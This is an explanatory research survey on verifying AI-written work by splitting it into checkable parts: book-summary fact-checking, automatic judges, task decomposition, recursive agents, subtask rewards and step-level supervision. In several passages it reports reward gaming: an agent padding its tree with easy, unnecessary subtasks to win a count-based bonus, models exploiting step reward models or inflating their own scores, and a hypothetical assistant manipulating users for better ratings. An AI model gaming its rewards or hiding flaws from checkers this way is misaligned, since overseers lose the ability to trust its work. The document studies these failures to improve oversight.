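Annotators marked every claim as accurate in only five of the 130 summaries. Most of the inaccurate claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship. For about half of them, no passage directly contradicted the claim, so the annotator had to infer that it was false. For example, according to one summary, a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business. In the book, the father bribes people to get his son the job the son really wants.

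Checking the claims in a summary does not reveal what the summary leaves out. Kim and colleagues used the annotators' general comments to identify omissions, and found that between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked key events, depending on the model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 had about the same share of accurate claims, but annotators criticised GPT-4 Turbo's summaries for omissions more often.

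The annotators needed about 11 hours to check the five summaries of one book, or over five minutes per claim. Each received $200 per book, or $40 per summary. These figures don't include the time spent reading the book.

*VeriTrail* (2025) builds on this work, using 22 of the same books and storing the whole tree of original chunks and intermediate summaries. In its final summaries, 14% of the claims lacked full support in the book. A checker can follow a false claim down the tree to find out whether the model misread the book, which makes the leaf summary wrong, or summarized the chunks correctly and made the mistake while merging summaries higher up.

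### Whether automatic judges find the false claims

Human checking costs $40 per summary, which is too expensive for routine use, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books. Annotators had marked 654 of the claims as accurate and 69 as inaccurate. The model judged one claim at a time, with different kinds of evidence from the book.

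Over 90% of the claims were accurate, so a judge that approved every claim would score over 90% on a simple count of right answers. Kim and colleagues instead used F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for false claims is high only if the judge finds most of them and rarely rejects true ones.

| Judge | Evidence | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by a search program | 0.25 |
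| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the annotators | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

A judge with a score of 0.58 might catch 40 of the 69 false claims and wrongly reject 29 true ones. Kim and colleagues concluded that even their best judge was too unreliable to use. The judge did much better with the whole book than with selected passages, even passages chosen by someone who knew the story. A reader may need to know what happened earlier in the book to see that a short quotation supports a claim.

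*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests judges on pairs of claims, so that a judge can't score well by approving too much. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs, each with a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. The judge gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A judge that always answers "true" scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. The set cost only $3,330, or about $3.33 per pair, because the readers didn't have to be paid to read the books. But people wrote the false claims for the test, so these may differ from the mistakes models make in summaries.

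Newer models do better but are still far from reliable. *LongNovel* (2026) tested them on 600 summaries of passages from Chinese and English fiction, at four lengths from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contained false statements. Some were mistakes that models made while summarising, and others were errors that models deliberately inserted into human-written summaries, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause and effect.

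The results are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the percentage of false summaries that the judge rejects and the percentage of accurate ones that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
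| DeepSeek V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

*LongNovel* reports that performance tends to fall as the text gets longer. That holds for most of the models but not for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best single judge at the two greatest lengths. Each of those lengths had only 100 summaries, so the figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 100,000 tokens is 75% to 90%. More capable models were already available when the study appeared, so its figures are not an upper limit on how well models could perform in 2026. But they show that several recent models misjudged a large share of summaries even though the whole passage fit in their context windows.

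The judges also often rejected an accurate summary because it used different words from the novel or left out a minor detail. Sometimes a judge reported an error and offered a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

*LongNovel* also tested whether splitting the check would help. A program cut each summary into short segments and matched them with the most relevant parts of the novel. The judge then assessed each segment separately, and the summary passed only if every segment did. GPT-5.2 gained one or two percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores. DeepSeek V3 fell to about the level of guessing, probably because more segments mean more chances to make a mistake, and one wrong rejection fails an accurate summary.

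Training a judge specifically for this task had a larger effect. The small open model Qwen3-8B rose from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens after training on examples of up to about 32,000 tokens. However, the same process produced both the training examples and the test, including the planted errors. The model may have learned partly to recognise planted errors, which would help less with the mistakes in an ordinary summary.

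Ou and Lapata's evidence that source passages help at each merging step relies on automatic measures, so the weakness of automatic judges affects it too. Two of these measures, SummaC and AlignScore, compare a summary with its source in small pieces. *LongNovel* notes that such measures often miss false statements about long texts because they can process only a little text at a time. Ou and Lapata saw some of their largest gains on these two measures when they replaced the intermediate summaries with source passages. Text may score well partly because it stays close to the source's wording.

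### What long context windows changed

Models with context windows of a million tokens can take in almost any novel whole, which the 2021 system could not. Given the entire chapter, a model can identify the request for the heroine's hand as an invitation to dance, and given the entire detective novel, it can connect the boot with the murderer. Most book summaries can therefore be written without splitting the book, though splitting may still improve them. In Ou and Lapata's tests, merging with source passages did better than giving the model as much of the document as fitted into its window.

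A model may use some parts of a text better than others even when the whole text fits in its context window. Kim and colleagues found that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book, though the model often received the whole book at once. The 2021 system had the opposite tendency.

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested how much having the text improves a model's summary of a book. They used 25 classics and two models with million-token context windows, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model summarised every book five times from memory, given only the title and author, and five times from the full text, while being told not to use what it already knew. The same two models then compared the summaries and chose the more complete one.

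On average, the summaries written from the full text did better than those written from memory. But for some books, including *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at least one of the models often did better from memory. *The Count of Monte Cristo* has close to half a million words and took up most of the context window. Some of the summaries Gemini wrote from the full text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. Fu and colleagues read a sample of the summaries for these four books and generally agreed with the automatic judges.

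The judges in this experiment compared the two summaries with each other without seeing the book. They were looking for missing information, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favour. The results therefore measure completeness better than accuracy. It is also impossible to know how much the models relied on memory when they had the text, because the books were classics and a model can recognise *Hamlet* without being told the title.

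Long context windows have changed much less for the person checking a summary, who still has to spend hours reading the book or rely on somebody else's account of it. Checking has become harder in one respect, because a model that summarises a book in one pass leaves no intermediate summaries to consult. The checker can ask the model for supporting passages, but a passage may need context that only a reader of the book has. If the summary omits an important event, the checker has no claim to look up.

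## Who chooses the subtasks

A short program split up the books that Wu and colleagues' model summarised. People can also design a split for one kind of task, or the model can choose a new split for each task. The choice determines what a judge sees.

A fixed rule is the easiest to check, because an auditor can run it again and confirm that the pieces match. For the book system, she would also need the random number that shifts the cuts. The model doesn't make the cuts, so it can't arrange the pieces to its advantage, and a rule that puts every paragraph into some chunk leaves nothing out at the bottom of the tree. But the rule ignores meaning, so confirming that the program followed it doesn't show that the cuts were sensible. This is how a request for a dance was misread as a marriage proposal.

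A split designed by people suits work that follows a known process. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025), a survey of ways to improve answers by using more computation, gives the example of a system that writes software in the traditional order of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. To address known weaknesses, designers can add steps such as rechecking an answer or removing irrelevant information that might mislead the model. An auditor can examine this split once, before the system runs. But the split is rigid and covers only what its designers thought of.

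A model can choose subtasks to suit the problem, but Yang and colleagues warn that it may skip necessary ones or add irrelevant ones. The subtasks also change from task to task, so an auditor who approves one set learns little about the next. She has to audit the choice of subtasks as well as the answers, particularly since a model could choose subtasks that hide a flaw. Many systems combine the approaches, with people writing the outline and the model filling in the details.

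### Splitting a program to help the person repairing it

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies which ways of splitting a task help people most. Competitive programming problems are short but difficult puzzles with automatic tests. GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem, and a model then divided the program into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. A person then had to find and fix the mistakes.

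Wen and colleagues defined the value of a split by how the repair went:

value = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt.

Here q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the time limit. The value is the area under q(t) from 0 to T. Suppose a program initially passes 40% of its tests and the limit is 60 minutes. If a programmer fixes it completely after 40 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36. If a better split lets her fix it after 10 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54.

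To collect examples, the researchers had programmers repair differently split versions of programs and write down how each split had helped or hindered them. They selected five pairs of splits in which one had clearly worked better and the comments explained why. These pairs went into the prompts for three steps:

1. Critique: a model predicts what a person would find unhelpful about a split.
2. Refine: a model rewrites the split to address the critique.
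3. Rank: a model compares the candidates and picks the one likely to help most.

Dividing a program into functions can change what it does, and the person would then be checking a different program. The researchers therefore rejected a split if its outputs on the test cases differed from the original's. The alternative was to ask GPT-4 to write its solutions in pieces from the start, but it solved slightly fewer problems that way, 16.7% instead of 18.3%.

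The human study took 177 hours and involved 30 Python programmers, 11 of them experts. They worked on 30 problems that the model's original programs had failed to solve.

| Programmers | Fully repaired without a split | Fully repaired with the learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the split, non-experts did about as well as experts without it. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to produce programs that passed 68% of the tests. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems.

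Some splits helped by exposing a wrong approach. In one program about opening and closing doors, the function `toggle_doors` relied on `toggle_single_door`. The names showed that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the problem affected one another.

People were poor at telling in advance which split would help. When they compared two splits without repairing the programs, they picked the more valuable one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. So a split that looks clear to its designer may not help the people who use it, and finding out requires measuring how well they work with it.

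Wen and colleagues also compared splits made by a fixed rule with splits made by a model, using GPT-4 to judge whether its own programs were correct. The rule moved each loop and if-statement into its own function.

| What GPT-4 judged | Correct judgments, APPS problems | Correct judgments, Code-Contests problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 10.2% | 26.7% |
| Split by the fixed rule | 30.0% | 46.7% |
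| Split by a prompted model | 32.7% | 53.1% |
| Split by the learned method | 42.9% | 62.5% |

The fixed rule accounts for more than half of the total improvement, even though it doesn't depend on what the program is for. GPT-4 remained a bad judge in every case. Only 18.3% of its original APPS programs passed all their tests, so a judge that rejected every program would have scored about 82% if the comparison covered all of them.

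The study used older models, so its figures do not show how much splitting a program would help someone check code written by a model from 2026. The non-experts were also fairly skilled programmers. Wen and colleagues did not test programs chosen for subtle mistakes that people tend to overlook, the kind an auditor would worry about most.

### Agents that split their own tasks

Since late 2025, several research groups have built agents that divide a task and call copies of themselves, or other models, to do the parts. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a variable in a Python session holds the long prompt, and the model starts with little more than the prompt's length and opening. The model then writes code to look at passages, cut up the text, send the pieces to further model calls and combine the results.

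An auditor can read this code. If it loops over every line of a document, she knows that every line went to a model. But the model often searches for likely keywords first and processes only what it finds, so she has to ask what the search missed.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters who splits the problem, though they did not score the subtasks. They gave GPT-5.2 hard problems with interdependent parts. In one version, they also gave it hints on how to split the problems.

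| Problems solved | Without the Python session | With the model's own split | With hints on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Only the last two versions let the model run code, which may explain part of its gains in chess and logic. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse when it organised the work itself, but the hints more than made up for the loss. Someone has to understand a problem's structure to write such hints.

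Allowing the copies to make further calls had mixed effects. On questions that require comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5's score rose from 58.0 with one level of calls to 76.0 with three. On a task that involves labelling and counting entries, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, which spread to more calls when there were more levels.

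*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of these experiments with other models. On the same labelling task, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without splitting, 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7. DeepSeek's initial rise is hard to interpret, because in an early run that scored zero, it had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. Each figure also comes from a single run on 20 questions. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked to find some "magic numbers" in a text and instead gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

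### Rewarding solved subtasks

These agents used mostly existing models. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model to delegate by scoring every node of its task tree:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeeded).

With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task and has two of its four subtasks succeed receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The bonus is for models that delegate too little, and the researchers set λ to zero in two of their three benchmarks. A program checked the subtasks in a crafting game, and GPT-5-mini judged those for web research and for questions about long transcripts. The agent trained with delegation answered 40% of 50 web research questions, compared with 24% for an agent trained without it, but took 18 times as long on questions that both answered.

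When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of subtasks solved instead of the share solved, the agent learned to create many easy, unnecessary subtasks. Its success on the actual tasks then collapsed.

Rewarding the share removes that incentive, but Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks does not show that they were the right subtasks to create. Suppose an agent in the crafting game has to make a beehive and asks a copy of itself to make a chest. The copy makes the chest and earns full marks, but the beehive is no closer to completion. The first agent will probably fail its own task, so the reward used by Gandhi and colleagues does penalise bad splits indirectly. But it doesn't show which subtask was the mistake, and it doesn't penalise an agent that makes the unnecessary chest as well as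 the beehive.

Lyu and colleagues therefore added a reward for the split itself:

reward for a subtask = success of the whole task × (leaves below the subtask / all leaves in the tree).

A leaf that the agent delegates directly counts as one. In a successful tree with ten leaves, a subtask that accounts for four of them scores 0.4, and in a failed tree it scores zero. The score measures how much of the work went through a subtask, which is only a rough guide to whether the work was necessary. All leaves count equally, so splitting a subtask into more pieces raises its share even if the extra pieces contribute nothing.

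The researchers also changed how the agent scores subtasks. Before delegating a subtask, the agent writes a list of weighted success criteria, which it can't change once it sees the result. The same model later applies them. To make the criteria reflect real success, the researchers ran the same subtask several times during training, had a program or another model check which attempts succeeded, and rewarded criteria that ranked the successful attempts above the failed ones.

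In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) had a separate model split tasks into subtasks. This "proposer" explores an environment such as a set of phone apps, carries out a task there, and saves the state of the environment after each subtask as a checkpoint. A "solver" then attempts the task without seeing the checkpoints. It gets full reward for finishing the task. Otherwise, its reward is the share of checkpoints it reached, so reaching two of three earns 0.67.

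Partial rewards help because the training method learns from differences in score between attempts, and there are no differences when every attempt at a hard task scores zero. By the end of training, about 22% of the solver's attempts scored zero with subtasks, compared with 39% without them.

| What the researchers added | Benchmark | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for subtasks (Gandhi and colleagues) | Crafting game | 79% | 89% |
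| Training to write better criteria (Lyu and colleagues) | Crafting game | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| Training to write better criteria (Lyu and colleagues) | Coordination game | 51.1% | 60.3% |
| Reward for the split (Lyu and colleagues) | Crafting game | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Reward for the split (Lyu and colleagues) | Coordination game | 60.3% | 65.1% |
| Subtasks with checkpoints (Liu and colleagues) | Household tasks | 65.7% | 84.3% |
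| Subtasks with checkpoints (Liu and colleagues) | Science tasks | 24.7% | 42.9% |
| Subtasks with checkpoints (Liu and colleagues) | Phone apps | 45.8% | 59.7% |

The reward for the split helped only in the coordination game, where subtasks depend on one another, and there it raised success on the two hardest levels but lowered it on medium tasks. Lyu and colleagues also added the reward, but not their scoring criteria, to the method of Gandhi and colleagues, and it made almost no difference in either game. They tested one small model on two artificial benchmarks and acknowledge that a model that scores its own subtasks might learn to inflate the scores.

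The gains from checkpoints are larger, but Liu and colleagues changed both the tasks the proposer built and how finely the solver was rewarded, so either change could have contributed. Checkpoints brought little consistent benefit on simple phone-app tasks.

The proposer also earned a bonus for each subtask it declared, much like the bonus that went wrong in the crafting game. Liu and colleagues excluded repeated subtasks from the bonus and then checked for padding. They traced the final state of the apps back to the proposer's actions that had produced it or supplied information for it. A larger share of actions contributed when the proposer declared subtasks than when it did not. This check comes closer to measuring whether the subtasks were the right ones than a count of how many the solver completed.

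All these rewards are meant to get more tasks finished. A tree that helps an agent finish its task may still be hard for a person to check. Only Wen and colleagues measured the benefit to people.

### Testing a split

Someone who wants to rely on a split can ask whether the parts cover the whole task, whether the answer follows from them, and whether a judge can assess each part alone. A web research question used by Gandhi and colleagues illustrates these checks. It describes a state in Southeast Asia that Europeans conquered in the early 16th century. An adviser there forgave a prince who had harmed his child, and the prince became the state's last ruler. A legend linked to him tells of a mystical woman on a mountain who set conditions for marriage. The question asks when a film detailing these conditions came out, and the expected answer is 1962.

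Suppose an agent splits the question like this:

1. Which state was it?
2. Who was its last ruler?
3. Which legend about a woman on a mountain is linked to him?
4. When did a film of the legend come out?

To test coverage, a checker lists what the question requires and looks for a subtask that deals with each requirement. She doesn't need to know any of the answers. Here, no subtask checks the story about the adviser, although checking it would help to confirm that the agent has the right state. No subtask checks that the film includes the woman's conditions either.

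In one of the programs that Wen and colleagues studied, people noticed a gap of this kind from the function names alone. When they saw the two functions for special cases, `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`, side by side, they realized that a third case was missing.

A model can do the comparison too, but the result depends on the standard it applies. *EffGen* (2026), a system for small models, requires a good split to cover more than 90% of a task's requirements, among other conditions. A split that omits one requirement in twelve would meet this threshold, even though the answer might depend on the omitted one. Coverage also doesn't rule out unnecessary parts. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct other models, tells its automatic judge to watch for invented subproblems that don't correspond to the task.

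To test whether the answer follows, the checker supposes that every part is correct and asks whether the final answer could still be wrong. In the film example it could, because there may be two films of the legend and the fourth subtask may give the correct date of the wrong one. The agent should instead list all the films of the legend and find which one details the conditions. If the list is complete and only one film fits, the answer must be its date. The climate report that counts the same farmland twice also fails this test.

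The last test concerns what each judge needs to know. Nobody can judge an answer to "Who was its last ruler?" without knowing which state it refers to, so the agent has to name the state in the subtask. A judge can then look up the ruler without following the rest of the work. But her approval doesn't show that the agent chose the right state, since she may correctly approve the last ruler of the wrong one. The list of films is harder to judge, because confirming that each film exists doesn't show that none is missing.

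Smaller subtasks are often easier to judge, but they leave more connections to check. *LAGO* (2026) studied a system in which one model splits tasks for others. It found that training the splitting model produced smaller subtasks that were easier to verify, but that the system then failed some tasks it had previously solved.

Researchers have also tried to measure the quality of a split automatically. *OrchestraBench* (2026) compares a model's split with a reference split. In 40 runs of simple three-step arithmetic tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got the right answer, whether or not it split the task. It produced all three intermediate results when it split the task, but only 37% of them on average when it did not, which left a checker with little to examine. This measure needs a reference split that everyone accepts, which few open-ended tasks have.

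*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) found that agents that completed more of their subgoals on a website were more likely to finish the whole task. This is evidence that the subgoals were related to the task, but it does not show that they covered all of it. In the film example, an agent that identifies the state, the ruler and the legend is more likely to reach the right answer, even though no subtask checks which film it has found.

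## How well one piece can be judged on its own

Splitting a task makes it easier to check only if judges can assess each part without seeing the rest. Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step at a time and none saw the review.

For each review, an Ought employee read the full text and wrote a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee then wrote an argument for the claim, even if it was false. A second reader of the review added rebuttals, which were quotations that undermined the argument.

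Ought prepared three versions of each argument. The first contained only the claim. The second had one level of support, with quotations for and against the claim. The third had two levels, with subclaims supporting the claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, assumed the subclaims were true, and estimated how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

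Participants who saw only the claim had nothing to go on. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. The arguments helped somewhat:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One level | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two levels | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

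Judges who saw single steps accepted few false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

Even these results depend on choices that Ought made after seeing the data. For each version, it chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgments that accepted as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. For two-level arguments, the best rule used roughly the judges' lowest estimate and failed a step if this was below 23%. With the median estimate and a pass mark of 75%, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, so the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false.

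Under a third rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them judges had overlooked a lack of evidence for part of the claim. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Several remarks in the review suggested that they were older, including one that a member had finished college, but this was hard to show in a 200-character quotation. A judge who saw only the quotations couldn't tell that "kids" was an insult rather than a reference to their age.

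In another case, the judges had all they needed but still missed a gap between the subclaims and the claim. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Rebuttals had to be quotations, so they could not be used to explain this gap.

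The same rule rejected 12 true claims. For half of these, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a paragraph in a review can make clear that a film is good even if no single sentence does.

Ought listed several weaknesses of the experiment. Its own employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. Some judges of two-level arguments also saw more text than judges of one-level arguments. The results therefore don't show that a second level helped, and they may not apply to claims that need longer chains of inference.

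### Judging the steps of a calculation

Steps in mathematics should be easier to judge than remarks about films, because a step usually either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Research on judging steps has mostly been about training. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on its final answer, whereas process supervision gives it feedback on each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

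For each test problem, the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step.

| How the model learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
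| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training with feedback on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training to imitate full solutions, but more of those right answers relied on bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12 after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

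The reward model trained only on final answers was surprisingly good at detecting bad steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, in tasks where a bad step can lead to a good score. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

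People also disagreed about the steps. The 19.8% in the first row is an average over raters. Counting only the solutions that both raters marked as faulty gives 7.9%, and counting those that either rater marked gives 31.7%.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger comparison, run at OpenAI with GPT-4 and MATH, a dataset of harder competition problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They had the correct final answer but no worked solution. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since these revealed the model's mistakes. The training set contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

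The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it, and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. The solution it scored highest, out of up to 1,860 per problem, had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

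The two reward models had learned from different solutions as well as different kinds of feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the feedback, which came from their large step-trained model instead of human labelers. Feedback on steps produced better reward models at every amount of data tested.

Uesato and colleagues had found that step feedback and outcome feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to scale. In the small-model experiments, a little step feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better as more of it was used. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. Harder problems also favour step feedback. If most solutions to a problem contain an error, knowing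 that a particular solution is wrong adds little information, so it helps to know where the error is.

The 78.2% figure measures how often the final answer was correct, not how many of the chosen solutions were sound at every step. Neither study tests whether the written steps produced the answer.

Judges in these experiments also had far more context than Ought's participants, because they saw the problem and every earlier step. The studies therefore show that people and models can often tell whether a step is right when they know what it builds on, but not that they can judge it in isolation.

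### Step checking in 2025 and 2026

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that reward models trained on steps typically fail on problems harder than those in the two datasets above, and that they do worse than a general model prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against these reward models can learn to exploit their mistakes, as with other reward models.

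Researchers have tried to build step judges that need fewer step labels and are harder to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types. This requires no step labels, but an output can have the right type and the wrong content. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and rewards it only for predicting whether a whole solution is correct. This training also improves its ability to find bad steps. Researchers have also applied step checking outside mathematics, for example to biology laboratory protocols in *BioPRM* (2026).

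Mathematical proofs often can't be judged by their final answer, because the problem already states what to prove. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. Human experts scored the first training examples. A verifier that learns only from scores can give a flawed proof the low score it deserves while citing flaws that don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether each alleged flaw was real and justified the score. With this feedback, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second judge also supplied those ratings.

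Shao and colleagues report that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. The verifier has to search the whole proof, but the second judge can then look for the particular problem the verifier described.

They also trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. If its output follows the required format, its reward is

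reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism.

The accuracy of the score the model gives its own proof is 1 minus the difference between that score and the verifier's. If a proof has a fatal error and the verifier scores it 0, the model receives 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and describing the error well, and 0 for rating it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so reporting errors raises the reward, but correcting them raises it more.

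The finished model fully solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For these problems, the model generated many proofs, checked each one 64 times and kept revising. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real flaws in its proof. The hardest Olympiad problems remained difficult for it.

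Sixty-four checks by one model can all miss the same mistake, so the strongest evidence comes from the human experts who marked the final proofs. The results support automatic checking in mathematics, but the judge in this case read the whole argument.

### Checking single claims

Prose can be split into claims in much the same way as a solution into steps. Kim and colleagues did this with book summaries. An earlier version of the method, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used biographies that language models had written about 183 people. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and looks for each fact in a trusted source:

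score = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text.

A biography with 35 facts, 21 of which Wikipedia supports, scores 60%. Scoring individual facts is more precise than scoring whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human annotators scored three systems from early 2023, giving InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Where two people checked the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. Short claims about people's lives therefore seem much easier to judge than Ought's film arguments.

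The score rests on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The score also doesn't account for omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scored well even though it never explained how she returned to the line of succession after being removed.

Having people check one biography cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its best variants gave systems overall scores within two percentage points of the human scores. Its verdicts on individual facts can be less accurate than this suggests, because facts it wrongly accepts and facts it wrongly rejects cancel out in the overall score.

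Some facts make sense only in relation to others. If a biography wrongly describes a woman as a footballer, a later statement about the club she captained has nothing to refer to. Annotators marked such facts as irrelevant. In other cases, the split itself removes what a judge needs. Suppose a report contains this accurate sentence about an invented trial:

"The Northfield trial began in 2023, enrolled 4,000 households and cut food waste by 30% among families with children."

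A program might split it into three claims, which a judge compares with the published results:

| Claim | What the results show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Northfield trial began in 2023. | It started in March 2023. | Supported |
| The Northfield trial enrolled 4,000 households. | 4,000 households took part. | Supported |
| The Northfield trial cut food waste by 30%. | Waste fell by 12% across all households. | Contradicted |

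The sentence is true but scores two out of three, because the program left the words "among families with children" out of the last claim. If the report itself had left out those words, and the judge saw only the results for families with children, she would make the opposite mistake and approve a misleading claim. And if the program had produced "It cut food waste by 30%", she couldn't check the claim without finding out what "it" was.

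*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes that a good claim should stand on its own and include as little extra information as possible. The third claim needs the missing words, but it doesn't need the starting date or the number of households. If it included a wrong date, the claim about food waste would fail because of an error that another claim already covers.

Splitting errors of this kind seem fairly uncommon in short texts. *VetScore* (2026), which checked answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 splits examined by hand. Five of the 11 slightly changed the meaning of a claim, and two left a pronoun or similar reference unexplained. Correcting the problems hardly changed the scores.

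### When splitting helps fact-checking

A judge giving one verdict on a long claim may let its true parts outweigh a false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two of three statements can lead a model to approve all three, even when the third is false. Judging the statements separately exposes the false one.

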